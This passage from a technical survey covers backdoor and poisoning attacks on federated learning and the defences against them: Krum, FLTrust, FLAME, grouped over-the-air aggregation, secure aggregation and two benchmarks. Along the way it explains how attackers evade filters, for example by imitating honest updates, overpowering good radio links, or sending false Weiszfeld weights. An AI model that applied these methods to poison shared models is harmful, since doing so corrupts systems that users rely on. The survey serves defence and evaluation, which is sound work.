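| Backdoor with limits on length and direction | 71.3% / 76.0% | 93.0% / 99.5% |
| Imitation of honest updates | 91.8% / 100% | 93.1% / 99.7% |

Krum chose a malicious update in 29 of 100 rounds, up from 9 with a less adapted attack. Three of ten updates were malicious, so a random choice would have picked one in about 30 rounds, and Krum did no better than that against the more adapted attack.

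Skew made little difference to the attack's success in the range tested. Attack success under Krum was 99.9% at α = 0.7, 98.0% at α = 0.5 and 98.2% at α = 0.3. Subramanian and colleagues warn that stronger skew could hinder the attack, because the attackers' own data would then be a poor guide to honest updates. They did not test α = 0.1, where A3FL did so well against Krum. The attack was also sometimes visible in the model's accuracy, which fell below 75% in six of the 100 rounds in one set of runs.

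Malicious devices took part in every round, an assumption that favors the attacker. If devices were selected at random, 30 of the 100 would have to be malicious to average three attackers per round. A single attacker per round still reached 98.2%, but averaging one per round under random selection would require 10 malicious devices.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested an attack that adapts its trigger during training, with 200 devices and one attacker in every tenth round. Without any defence, its success rate reached 95.7% on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5 and 90.9% on Tiny-ImageNet at the extreme α of 0.01. In separate tests with a quarter of devices malicious, Krum filtered the attack better when devices had similar data.

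### Why the studies disagree

*A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) found that skew helps an attacker even when the server filters nothing. In its collaborative attack, all malicious devices pulled the shared model towards the same backdoored model, which the attacker had trained in advance. With 1% of devices malicious, the success rate rose from 79.9% at α = 100 (low skew) to 83.3% at α = 0.01 (high skew). The success rates of simple data poisoning and model replacement changed little over the same range.

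Their explanation is that skew scatters the honest updates, which then cancel one another and offer less resistance. In the worst case they consider, f of N devices are malicious and each pulls with strength ψ. The honest updates, each of strength 1, all push back at an angle β to the line of the pull. The attackers prevail if

fψ ≥ (N − f) cos β

With ψ = 0.95, the average in the experiments, attackers need 34% of the devices at β = 60°, 15% at 80° and 2% at 89°. The published theorem approximates cos β as 1 − β²/2, with β in radians. This approximation reaches zero at 81°, where it would imply that no attackers are needed, but the exact condition still requires 14%. The theorem therefore exaggerates how much strong skew helps attackers, and the measured benefit was only 3.4 points.

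Lai and colleagues' attackers also avoided the difficulty that Zawad and colleagues had identified. They trained the backdoored model on pooled data from all compromised devices, so no attacker depended on one device's skewed data. Pooling reduces the shortage of target-class samples, which *SPA* (2025), a paper presenting another attack, describes as the main problem that skew causes for attackers.

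Average success rates can hide large differences between devices. In one of Lai and colleagues' tests on FEMNIST, the backdoor worked 98% of the time on the 1% of honest devices it affected most, but only 32% of the time on the less affected half. The most affected devices had class mixes closer to that of the attackers' pooled data. Ranking the devices by attack success creates part of the gap in success rates, but not the link to class mix.

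Results also differ because some studies use a filter and others do not. *MARS* (2025) reports that FLAME's overall defence score against one attack was 86% at α = 10 but only about 30% under stronger skew. *FedBAP* (2025) found that most existing defences weakened with skew, even against a simple fixed trigger. These results show that skew makes filtering harder, which is compatible with the finding that it also makes the backdoor harder to plant. One detector in *MARS* instead did worse when devices had similar data, possibly because the attack then changed the model less.

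Studies also define skew differently. *MARS* and *SPA* treat α = 10 as no skew, but among the drones that value reduced detection from 100% to 8%. *BackFed* (2025), a project to standardize such experiments, lists studies that differ in α (0.2, 0.5 or 0.9), in learning rate, and in whether attackers share one data set or take part at fixed intervals. *BackFed* also found that most implementations add the trigger after rescaling the image's pixel values, an error that makes their results unreliable.

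Combining defences can still stop backdoor attacks when data is moderately skewed. In *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), which tested this at α = 0.5, an attacker with full knowledge of the defences needed to control between one and four of 20 devices to defeat any single defence. The same attacker failed against three combinations of defences, even with eight devices.

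## Security effects of the radio link

Most of the attacks described so far would work just as well if every device were connected by cable. Radio makes other attacks possible, because anyone in range can receive a transmission or interfere with it. It also allows many devices to transmit at once so that their updates add up in the air. This saves time, but the server then receives only the sum, and most robust aggregation rules need the individual updates.

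### Overhearing honest updates

The attackers in earlier sections used data on compromised devices to estimate what honest updates look like. *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) proposed an attacker that listens to other devices' uploads instead. The attacker takes part in training as a legitimate device but has no training data. In each round it receives the other devices' models over the air, builds its own model from them and uploads it, so it has to transmit after the others.

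The attacker wants to raise the shared model's error while staying within a set distance of the shared model. It first calculates the cosine between every pair of overheard models, which gives a graph in which similar models have strong links. A graph autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a graph and rebuilds it, then produces an altered version of this graph. If the rows of F are the overheard models and B is a matrix calculated from the original graph, then S = B⁻¹F holds the features of the models with their similarities removed. The attacker combines these features with the corresponding matrix B̂ of the altered graph:

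F̂ = B̂S

One row of F̂ becomes the malicious model. It consists of genuine features in a false arrangement.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on support vector machines, a simple kind of classifier, with 5 to 25 honest devices. In a test with five devices on MNIST, the accuracy of two devices' own models fell from 75% to 55% and from 92% to 59%. The shared model's accuracy fluctuated around 82% on MNIST, 81% on Fashion-MNIST and 25% on CIFAR-10. The only accuracy given for training without an attack is 96%. That is implausible for so simple a classifier on CIFAR-10, so the attack probably lowered accuracy there by less than 71 points. With 15 honest devices, average accuracy fell by about 20%, 37% and 12% on the three data sets.

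*Leverage Variational Graph Representation For Model Poisoning on Federated Learning* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presents a second version of the attack, which builds its graph from 100 to 300 of the model's parameters and selects which overheard models to use. It works with a single overheard model but does more damage with more of them. As the number of overheard devices rose from 1 to 25, the average accuracy of the devices' models fell by 25% to 32%. The shared model lost little accuracy, which the paper presents as a way to avoid suspicion. In another test, with only three honest devices, raising the number of attackers from one to five reduced accuracy by just 4% to 12%. Sending random noise did more damage in these experiments but was easier to detect.

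Both papers state that existing defences fail to detect the attack, but they tested only one check, the distance between each device's model and the new shared model. Neither tested the median, Krum or norm bounding. The malicious model was closer to the shared model than the honest ones were. However, the shared model already includes the malicious one, so an attacker with a large weight pulls the shared model towards their own. Suppose five honest models have a parameter value of 0 and the malicious model has a value of 1. With equal weights, the average is 0.17 and the malicious model is the furthest from it. If the attacker claims enough samples to get 60% of the weight, the average is 0.6 and the malicious model is the nearest.

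Encryption may prevent an attacker from reading the updates at all. Wi-Fi networks protected by WPA2 or WPA3 encrypt traffic between the device and the access point. In 5G, phones and base stations must support encryption of user data, although operators may leave it off. Applications usually add TLS, which encrypts data from the device to the server. An attacker who is on an open Wi-Fi network or knows the password of a WPA2 home network may avoid the radio encryption but would still have to defeat TLS.

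Both papers respond that attackers can sometimes break encryption, and cite research on TLS. One cited attack, DROWN, exploited servers that still supported an obsolete protocol, and another study found servers that mishandled the keys for resuming connections. Operators can correct these faults, which don't give an attacker a general way to read encrypted radio traffic. The experiments simply gave the attacker the unencrypted models.

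An eavesdropper could more plausibly overhear updates with over-the-air aggregation, in which devices send them as analogue signals without ordinary encryption. But the devices transmit at the same time, so the eavesdropper, like the server, receives a mixture of their signals. The graph attacks need individual devices' models, and an eavesdropper could approximate one only by being much closer to that device than to the others.

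### Weak links and missing classes

A phone in a basement or at the edge of a cell may often fail to deliver its update. If the server averages only the updates it receives, these phones lose influence on the model, as do devices that miss a deadline. Under label skew, the model may also lose most of its training data for the classes these phones hold.

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning in Unreliable Wireless Networks*, analysed this effect. Let π_i be the probability that the server picks device i in a given draw, e_i the probability that its upload fails, and a_ic the share of class c in its data. If the server gives equal weight to every update it receives, the effective share of class c in training is approximately

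Σ π_i (1 − e_i) a_ic / Σ π_i (1 − e_i)

Suppose ten of 100 phones hold only pictures of trucks and no other phone has any. If all phones hold equal amounts of data, trucks make up 10% of the data. If uploads fail 80% of the time on those ten phones and 5% of the time on the rest, trucks make up only 2.3% of the data behind the updates that arrive. More training does not correct this, because uploads from the same phones keep failing.

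The paper's method, FedCote, changes the selection probabilities so that the effective class mix matches the true one. In the example, the server would give the ten phones 35% of its selections instead of 10%. FedCote does not need to control transmission power or bandwidth, so it can work with phones on 4G, 5G and Wi-Fi at once. In a test on MNIST with 20 devices and ten selections per round, failed uploads did much more harm to plain averaging when the devices held different classes. Several existing selection rules converged to biased models, and pow-d, which favours devices with a high error, did not converge. FedCote adapted better to the failures.

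The experiment had no attackers, but an attacker could exploit a rule that compensates for poor links. Suppose one of the ten phones is malicious and has built up a record of failed uploads by not sending updates. If it then starts sending an update every time the server selects it, it supplies 4.8% of the updates that arrive, compared with 1.1% without FedCote's correction. The server could limit this by updating its estimate of the failure rate quickly, but the attacker may need only a few rounds to plant a backdoor.

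### Jamming chosen devices

An attacker can also cause transmission failures deliberately by jamming, which means drowning out a device's signal. Jamming does not require a compromised device, and encryption does not prevent it. *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks* (Shi and Sagduyu, 2022) studies how much damage an attacker can do by blocking only a few devices.

Ten simulated radio sensors learned to distinguish two types of signal. Each sensor had 1,000 samples, and the server gave all ten equal weight. After 100 rounds without an attack, the shared model was 94.4% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing.

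The attacker listens to the sensors' models for three rounds and measures how far each is from their average. To do the most damage by blocking uploads, it picks the sensors whose models differ most, because they probably hold data that no other sensor has. To do the most damage by blocking downloads, it picks the sensors whose models differ least, which tend to be the most accurate. The table shows the shared model's accuracy when the attacker blocks the same sensors in every later round:

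| Blocked transmissions | One sensor | Two sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads to the server | 91.4% | 87.3% |
| Downloads from the server | 63.1% | 60.5% |
| Both | 64.1% | 60.5% |

Blocking downloads does so much harm because the sensor never receives the new shared model. It keeps training its own old model and uploading the result, which the server averages with the others as if it were current. When the attacker blocked the same sensor's uploads instead, accuracy was 93.6%. The server could therefore avoid nearly all of this damage by rejecting models trained from an outdated version.

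The attack depended heavily on the choice of target. Blocking downloads to one randomly chosen sensor left accuracy at 95.1%. The attack was also weaker when the attacker changed targets. Accuracy was 93.5% when the attacker blocked downloads to an average of one sensor per round and at most two, because every sensor sometimes received the current model. Re-ranking the sensors each round also failed, leaving accuracy at 94.1%, because the jamming had changed the models the attacker was comparing.

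Differences in speed let the attacker save energy. In another experiment, six of the ten sensors needed two rounds to finish training, so the attacker had to jam them only every second round. An attack that exploited this reduced accuracy to 72.3% with an average of four blocked uploads per round, while simpler attacks left accuracy as high as 93.4%. Jamming can also fail. When its chance of success ranged from 81% to 97%, an attack on uploads and downloads that accounted for both this chance and the sensors' models reduced accuracy to 76.7% with seven targets, while simpler attacks left it as high as 87.1%.

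These results come from a very small group of sensors, so differences of a point or two mean little. Blocking downloads to one sensor even raised accuracy to 96.2%. The attacker also has to read the sensors' models in the first three rounds, which encryption would prevent. Shi and Sagduyu suggest that the attacker could instead watch how the sensors behave, for example whether they stop transmitting when a licensed user appears. In a large population spread over many cells, a single jammer would reach only a small share of the devices.

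Jamming could also support a poisoning attack. Blocking honest uploads raises the malicious share of the updates in a round, just as missed deadlines do. An attacker might also block the few devices whose data would correct a backdoor. The jamming experiments tested neither use.

### Adding updates over the air

If 100 phones upload separately on one channel, they need 100 time slots. With over-the-air aggregation they all transmit in the same slot, and the server receives

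y = Σ h_i b_i u_i + n

Here h_i is the channel gain, a complex number that describes how the signal's strength and phase change from device i to the server, b_i is the device's transmit scaling, u_i is its update and n is noise. The server sends a reference signal or uses other measurements so that each device knows its own h_i.

The sum is useful only if the updates arrive with equal strength and in phase. Each device therefore sets b_i = c/h_i, where c is the same for all devices. This is called power alignment. If k devices transmit, the server divides y by ck to get the average update plus noise n/(ck).

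A device in a deep fade, where its signal to the server is very weak, would need too much power to do this. With a gain of 0.1, it must transmit at ten times the amplitude, and so 100 times the power, of a device with a gain of 1. In *Over-The-Air Federated Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, Sifaou and Li (2022) therefore have devices stay silent in rounds when their gain is below a threshold, which is 0.1 in the experiments. The alternative is to lower c for all devices, which makes the noise relatively stronger.

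Under a common model of fading with an average power gain of 1, a threshold of 0.1 silences about 1% of devices in each round. Raising it to 0.2 silences 3.9% but allows c to double, which cuts the noise variance to a quarter. *Byzantine-Resilient Over-the-Air Federated Learning under Zero-Trust Architecture* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a rule is fair because every device has the same chance of being silenced. That holds when fading varies randomly from round to round. A phone that is always in a basement could be silenced in every round, and the model would lose the phone's data, as in the truck example.

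A device with a gain of 1 needs only a tenth of the amplitude that a device at the threshold of 0.1 needs. If it is malicious, it can ignore the power rule and transmit its update ten times as strongly without exceeding the normal power limit. The server still divides the sum by the number of devices, so the malicious update has ten times its normal weight. Devices with good links are therefore the most useful to compromise, and the server cannot shorten their updates because it never sees them individually.

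The transmitter's maximum power limits how much an attacker can scale up an update. It rules out multiplying an update by 10^20, which can ruin plain averaging in a digital system. In a round of 100 devices, replacing the whole model would take a factor of about 100, but an ordinary radio in this example allows a factor of only ten. However, if c stays fixed while honest updates shrink near convergence, honest devices transmit at lower power and the attacker's relative strength grows, as it does under a fixed norm bound. An attacker may also get around the power limit by modifying the radio or using several devices.

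Over-the-air aggregation could let an outsider poison the model. In a digital system, an upload corrupted by interference fails its error check, and the server treats it as lost. An analogue sum has no such check, so the server would include any signal that arrived in the right slot. An outsider who matched the timing and knew the channel to the server could add a chosen vector without joining the training.

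### Restoring robust rules with groups

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all compare separate updates, so they cannot work when the server receives only the sum. For the five updates in the earlier example (0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.20 and 5.00), the server would receive 5.56, which could also have come from five honest updates of about 1.11. Secure aggregation causes the same problem.

Some defences work even when the server receives only the sum of the devices' signals. In best-effort voting, described by Yao and colleagues, honest devices always transmit at full power so that attackers have no spare power to exploit. This does not remove malicious updates, and it gives more weight to devices with good links. In majority voting, devices send only one bit per parameter and the server follows the majority, which discards the size of each change. Yao and colleagues consider majority voting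 inadequate against strong attacks.

Most other defences divide the devices into groups. Sifaou and Li form the groups at random in each round and give each its own time slot. The devices in a group transmit together, so the server receives one average per group, and it then applies a robust rule to these averages. A single attacker can spoil the average of its whole group. The table shows the worst case for 100 devices, five of them malicious:

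| Arrangement | Time slots | Averages that five attackers can spoil |
|---|---|---|
| All devices together | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 10 groups of 10 | 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 20 groups of 5 | 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Separate uploads | 100 | 5 of 100 |

With 20 groups, at least 15 group averages contain no attacker's update in any round. With ten groups, only half the averages are clean when the five attackers are all in different groups, so clean averages are no longer a majority. If the grouping is random, this would happen in about a third of rounds, and therefore many times during training.

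To guarantee an honest majority, the server needs more than twice as many groups as attackers. With 100 devices, five attackers require at least 11 groups. Thirty attackers would require 61, which saves little compared with separate uploads. Grouping saves much more if only 0.1% of devices are malicious, since a round of 1,000 devices with one attacker needs only three groups. The server must still allow for rounds with more attackers than average.

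Sifaou and Li use the geometric median to combine the group averages. With B attackers and G groups, their bound on the final squared error is proportional to

((2 − 2α)/(1 − 2α))², with α = B/G

With 20 groups, this factor is 4 with no attackers, 9 with five and 121 with nine. The guarantee therefore becomes very weak well before attackers spoil half the groups. The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped error and perfect knowledge of the channels.

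An earlier version, Sifaou and Li (2021), *Robust Federated Learning via Over-The-Air Computation*, tested nine attackers among 100 devices on MNIST, with the devices split into 20 groups and similar data on each device. The attackers sent random vectors with a variance of 30. Plain over-the-air averaging failed, while the grouped method converged quickly. The grouped method's accuracy fell somewhat as the number of label-flipping attackers grew. Random vectors are easy for the geometric median to reject, and none of the attackers used a good link to transmit more strongly than the rule allowed.

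### Grouping devices with different data

Group averages are more alike than individual updates, but they can still differ too much for the geometric median to work well if each device holds data from only a few classes. The 2022 version therefore adds resampling, which is closely related to bucketing. The server repeatedly draws s group averages at random and averages them, using each group average at most s times. It then takes the geometric median of the results.

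As in bucketing, resampling can raise the spoiled share by a factor of s, so the guarantee requires B < G/(2s), where B is the number of attackers and G is the number of groups. With 20 groups, the server can tolerate nine attackers without resampling, four at s = 2 and three at s = 3.

Sifaou and Li tested the method on MNIST with some digits much rarer than others and only certain digits on each device. For such data they used the mimic attack. The table shows the accuracy of a small neural network after 500 rounds:

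| Attackers | No resampling | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 90.3% | 93.8% |
| 2 | 68.0% | 92.6% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 68.1% | 92.8% | 95.5% |

When all devices had similar data, the same network reached about 95% without resampling. Resampling thus recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to label skew. The results are weak evidence about security, however, because accuracy was slightly higher with attackers than without them. Five attackers also exceed the proven limit at both s = 2 and s = 3. Their copied updates did no visible harm, but five devices sending extreme values could have corrupted most of the resampled averages. The test images had the same imbalance as the training data, so the accuracy figures depend mainly on the common digits.

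Grouping can itself create differences between devices. Sifaou and Li point out that groups with later time slots could use the wait to train for longer. As with unfinished training, a robust rule might mistake the resulting differences for an attack. Their experiments avoided this by giving every device the same number of training steps.

### Calculating a geometric median from sums

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Machine Learning via Over-the-Air Computation*, found a way to calculate the geometric median without groups. They use the Weiszfeld algorithm, which reaches the median through a series of weighted averages. From a current estimate z, the next estimate is

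z_new = Σ β_i u_i / Σ β_i, with β_i = 1/‖u_i − z‖

when all devices start with equal weight. An update far from z gets a small β_i and has little influence. A minimum distance in the denominator prevents division by zero.

The numerator and denominator are both sums, so the devices can calculate them over the air. The server broadcasts its current estimate z, each device calculates its β_i, and all devices transmit β_i u_i and β_i together. The server then divides the sum of the β_i u_i by the sum of the β_i and broadcasts the result as the new estimate. For the five updates above, starting from z = 0, the first two estimates are 0.163 and 0.154, and later ones approach the median, 0.14.

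Each step takes another joint transmission, and the experiments allowed up to 1,000 steps per round. Separate uploads from 50 devices would take 50 time slots, so the method saves time only if it converges in fewer than 50 steps. Huang and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with evenly divided data. It withstood flipped labels and an attack that reversed the average model, with slightly lower accuracy than an ideal version without radio effects.

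The attackers in these tests changed their models but calculated β_i honestly. A real attacker could use a false value. In the first step of the example, the malicious device should use β = 0.2. If it uses 100 instead, the estimate rises from 0.163 to 3.86. The server cannot detect this because it receives only the two sums. Grouping avoids the problem because the server itself applies the robust rule to the group averages.

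### Choosing the groups

When devices are grouped at random, a few attackers can spoil many of the group averages. If the server could put all five attackers into one group, they would spoil only one of the 20 averages, and the system would be safe even with only ten groups. Yao and colleagues' method, FedSAC, therefore uses each device's past behaviour to decide how to group and weight the devices.

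Changing the groups each round makes it possible to judge individual devices from group averages. If 100 devices, including five attackers, are randomly split into 20 groups of five, an honest device shares a group with at least one attacker in about 19% of rounds, or about four rounds out of 20. A device that attacks every round would be in a group whose average is corrupted in all 20.

FedSAC checks each group's average against an update that the server computes itself, as FLTrust does for single devices, and keeps a reputation for each device. It groups devices by the ratio of their channel strength to their assigned weight. One reason is that the device with the lowest ratio limits how strongly its whole group can transmit, so a weak device in a group of strong ones would increase the noise for all of them. A distrusted device with a low weight has a high ratio, so such devices would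 also tend to be grouped together.

Yao and colleagues report that FedSAC performed nearly as well under attack as it did without attackers, and outperformed random grouping at various noise levels. It needed only a few groups, which preserves most of the time saved by over-the-air aggregation. But like FLTrust, it needs suitable data at the server, and as with MAB-RFL, an attacker could earn a good reputation before attacking. Assigning a malicious device a low weight also restrains it only if it transmits at the corresponding power.

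### Whether channel noise weakens attacks

Channel noise in an over-the-air sum can disturb a weak backdoor by randomly changing the parameters, but it does not reduce the malicious part of the sum. It adds a random error to the honest and malicious parts alike. Defences against backdoors sometimes add noise on purpose, but the server usually clips the individual updates first, which it has not done when the noise comes from the channel.

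Over many rounds, a persistent attack also moves the model further than noise does, because random shifts partly cancel while the attack's shifts add up. Suppose an attack shifts a parameter by 0.001 in every round and noise shifts it at random by about 0.01. If honest training corrected neither, each would move the parameter by about 0.1 after 100 rounds. After 1,000 rounds, the attack would move it by 1.0 and the noise by only about 0.3.

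The available theory and experiments suggest that noise makes defence harder. Sifaou and Li's error bound includes a noise term multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of attackers. With five attackers in 20 groups, the noise term is 2.25 times as large as with none. Smaller groups limit the damage from each attacker but leave more noise in each average. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, the gap between the radio version and the ideal version widened as the number of attackers increased. Noise strong enough to hide a backdoor's effect would also hide much of what honest devices contribute. Noise also makes honest group averages differ more, which makes a malicious average harder to distinguish from them.

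## Defences for unlike devices and how they have been tested

With over-the-air aggregation, the server cannot see individual updates, which most robust aggregation rules need. Other defences need clean data at the server, extra work on the devices or a limit on the number of attackers, and differences between devices can make each of these hard to provide. The table sorts defences by what they need. FLIP runs on the devices, and FLDetector compares each device's updates with its earlier ones.

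| Need | Examples | Weak devices | Many devices | Dissimilar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight of each update | Krum, median, FLAME | Fails if sub-models do not line up | Comparing every pair becomes slow | Possible, but honest updates stand out |
| Clean data at the server | FLTrust, AFLGuard, FedReason | Little affected | Little affected | Fails for classes the server lacks |
| Extra work on the device | FLIP, cryptographic proofs | Fails if the device is too slow | Enough honest devices must do it | Little affected |
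| Trusted hardware | Certified training software | Fails on cheap sensors | Expensive to provide | Little affected |
| A limit on attackers | Krum, trimmed mean, Catalyst | Deadlines and sub-models raise the malicious share | Small rounds exceed the limit by chance | The tolerable share falls |
| Past updates from each device | FLDetector, SecureAFL | Changing workloads look suspicious | Fails if devices seldom return | Little affected if each device's data stay the same |
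| Similar honest updates | Krum, FLAME | Unequal work makes updates differ | Little affected | Fails under strong skew |

Many defences have several of these needs. Krum, for example, needs access to individual updates, a limit on the number of attackers, and honest updates that resemble each other. Trusted hardware is a protected part of a processor that can certify which program ran. It can stop an attacker from replacing the training software, but not from putting false photographs on the phone.

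### FLTrust

With FLTrust, the server compares each device's update with one of its own. It first collects a small set of clean, labelled samples, called the root dataset. In every round it then takes four steps:

1. It trains the current model on the root dataset, which gives the update u_0.
2. It calculates the cosine between u_0 and each device's update. This is the device's trust score S_i, except that negative values become zero.
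3. It rescales every update to the length of u_0.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score:

Σ S_i (‖u_0‖/‖u_i‖) u_i / Σ S_i

Suppose u_0 = (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, and five devices return updates:

| Device | Update | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, data like the server's | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Honest, different data | (0.5, 0) | 0.6 | (0.5, 0) |
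| Honest, very different data | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | no influence |
| Attacker, reversed update | (−6, −8) | 0 | no influence |
| Attacker, partly aligned update | (0, 5) | 0.8 | (0, 0.5) |

The combined update is (0.25, 0.33). An attacker gains nothing by sending a long update or claiming many samples, because FLTrust rescales every update to the same length and ignores sample counts. Rescaling also removes the differences in length that unfinished training causes. But one honest device has no influence, and the second attacker has more weight than the honest device with somewhat different data.

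In FLTrust, the server trains one extra model per round and makes one comparison per device, which adds no work on the devices. Collecting the root dataset is harder, and *BackFed* objects that keeping clean data on the server contradicts the privacy purpose of federated learning. *Hammer and Anvil*, whose defence also needs such data, suggests using public data, samples from volunteers or a trusted participant.

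### FLAME

FLAME needs no clean data, but it relies on honest updates pointing in similar directions. The server calculates the cosine between every pair of updates and groups them with HDBSCAN, which finds dense clusters without a preset number. The server discards updates outside the group it judges honest. It then clips the rest to the median length of the updates, averages them and adds random noise in proportion to that median.

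If five updates have lengths of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 3.0, the limit is the median, 0.6. The limit falls as honest updates shrink near convergence, which avoids a weakness of fixed norm bounds. The noise is meant to erase what remains of a backdoor, but too much of it also reduces ordinary accuracy.

Like Krum, FLAME compares every pair of updates, which takes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 devices. In *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the server time of many defences on a small MNIST network. Most robust statistical rules, including the median and Krum, took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging. FLTrust and FLAME were among the faster of the effective defences. DeepSight, which also tests every device's model on up to 20,000 random inputs, took 1.7 million times as long as averaging.

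### A defence on the device

Backdoors last because honest training seldom corrects them, so FLIP changes how honest devices train. According to *BackFed*, a device reconstructs possible triggers from the model it has received by looking for a pattern that makes the model give a wrong output. It then adds this pattern to some of its own samples, keeps the correct labels and trains on them along with its ordinary data. Its update therefore weakens the link between the pattern and the wrong output.

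FLIP does not require the server to inspect anyone's update, and it still works if malicious devices skip the extra training, as long as enough honest ones do it. The devices must do more computation, since each adjustment to a trial pattern takes roughly as much as a training step. If a phone made 100 adjustments for each of ten classes, it would add about 1,000 steps' worth of computation to the 50 or 300 steps it normally takes.

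Slow phones might then miss the deadline. The operator could exempt them, but the model would unlearn backdoors only in rounds with enough fast phones. Searching for a small added pattern may also miss backdoors that don't use one, such as the one that made a model mislabel Southwest Airlines planes.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides individual updates behind random masks that cancel in the sum. Suppose phones A, B and C have the values 5, 3 and 2 for one parameter. Each pair agrees on a secret number, which one phone adds and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 10 for A and B, 4 for A and C, and 7 for B and C, the phones send:

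- A: 5 + 10 + 4 = 19
- B: 3 − 10 + 7 = 0
- C: 2 − 4 − 7 = −9

The server adds these and gets 10, the correct sum. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large number, so a masked value reveals nothing about the original.

If phone C's upload fails, the server gets 19 instead of 8 because C's masks no longer cancel. The phones therefore exchange shares of their secrets in advance to let the others help the server remove a missing phone's masks. This recovery takes extra communication and is needed more often when links are poor.

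Because the server sees only the sum of the phones' updates, it cannot use FLTrust, FLAME or Krum in their usual forms. Phones can clip their own updates before masking them, but a compromised phone can skip this step.

Zero-knowledge proofs can enforce the limit. The device sends a proof that its update is no longer than C, along with a commitment, which is a cryptographic value that fixes the update without revealing it. The server checks the proof and confirms that the committed update is the one in the sum. *Hammer and Anvil* notes that norm bounding is attractive for secure aggregation because such proofs can implement it efficiently.

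The burden on devices is still considerable. A simple design makes a separate commitment for each parameter. On a common elliptic curve, each commitment takes 32 bytes, compared with four for the parameter itself. For a model of Gboard's size, the commitments alone come to about 45 MB, which takes 45 seconds to upload at 1 MB/s and seven and a half minutes at 0.1 MB/s. Committing to many parameters at once avoids most of this upload, but the device must still do cryptographic calculations for every parameter.

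A proof of an update's norm also does not show that the update is benign. In the *Hammer and Anvil* experiments, one attacker among 20 devices scaled each update exactly to the norm bound and reached a 90% attack success rate on CIFAR-10.

### Two benchmarks

Defences are hard to compare when their developers test them under different conditions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues built a common benchmark, FLPoison, with 15 attacks and 17 defences. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, first with similar data on all devices and then with label skew at α = 0.5. Every device took part in every round, and all had equal weight.

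The table shows results for devices that trained for several steps per round. The MNIST columns give the average accuracy under eight attacks, most of which aim to lower it. The CIFAR-10 columns give the average success rate of seven targeted attacks, most of them backdoors.

| Rule | MNIST accuracy, similar data | MNIST accuracy, α = 0.5 | CIFAR-10 attack success, similar data | CIFAR-10 attack success, α = 0.5 |
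|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 75.1% | 56.5% | 41.6% | 55.8% |
| Median | 85.9% | 59.7% | 51.6% | 59.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 65.5% | 47.0% | 8.3% | 8.2% |
| FLTrust | 93.3% | 90.8% | 45.7% | 45.1% |
| FLAME | 85.9% | 70.9% | 21.4% | 20.3% |

FLTrust was the best of these rules against attacks on accuracy but stopped few of the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. Multi-Krum was better against targeted attacks but worse at protecting accuracy. An operator who does not know the attacker's aim therefore cannot choose a rule by testing it against only one kind of attack. FLTrust also had an advantage in these tests, because its root dataset followed the same distribution as the devices' data.

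Label skew lowered accuracy under all five rules on MNIST, but it did not consistently help the targeted attacks. Bucketing, which is meant to help with skew, did worse than Krum alone (29.5% compared with 45.8% on skewed MNIST). The benchmark applied Krum to the bucket averages, and attackers may have contaminated too many of them.

In a separate test on MNIST with 50 devices, Zhang, Liu and colleagues raised the share of malicious devices from 10% to 48%. Under attacks meant to reduce accuracy, it fell by about 35% with Krum, about 20% with FLAME and about 1% with FLTrust.

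*BackFed* focuses on backdoors and selects devices at random. The server drew ten of 100 devices per round for CIFAR-10, with α = 0.5, and 30 of 3,550 for FEMNIST, where each device held one person's handwriting. In both cases 10% of devices were malicious, and they attacked for 300 rounds after the model had converged. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 over the last 30 of those rounds. The IBA attack trains a neural network to generate its triggers.

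| Rule | Fixed trigger | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Median | 59.5% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Norm bounding | 48.9% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 31.9% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum, true number of attackers known | 12.2% | 60.5% | 100% |
| FLAME | 84.2% | 99.6% | 100% |

As with DOPA, part of IBA's success comes from weaknesses in the clean model, since IBA's triggers worked up to 60% of the time before any poisoning began.

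In *BackFed*, FLAME made the fixed-trigger attack more successful than under plain averaging. It caught only 11.5% of the malicious updates, and only 4.1% of the updates it excluded were malicious. Given the share of attackers, these figures imply that it excluded nearly half of the honest updates, which gave the malicious ones more weight. FLAME did much better in *FLPoison* at the same level of skew. One likely reason is that *BackFed* starts its attacks after convergence, when honest updates point in many directions. FLAME also had only ten updates to compare in each round.

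*BackFed* also measured how much defences reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. On FEMNIST, accuracy was 74.8% with plain averaging, 73.3% with norm bounding, 68.2% with Krum and 54.1% with the median. FLAME wrongly excluded 39% of updates in rounds without attackers, but its accuracy was still 72.6%.

### Tests that make defences look strong

In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed how 50 papers tested their defences. About 30% used MNIST, about half used similar data on all devices, and about 40% relied on simple attacks such as label flipping. Only 24% considered large populations from which the server draws a few devices per round. Only 4% reported results for individual devices, so a defence could ruin the model for some users without affecting the published average much.

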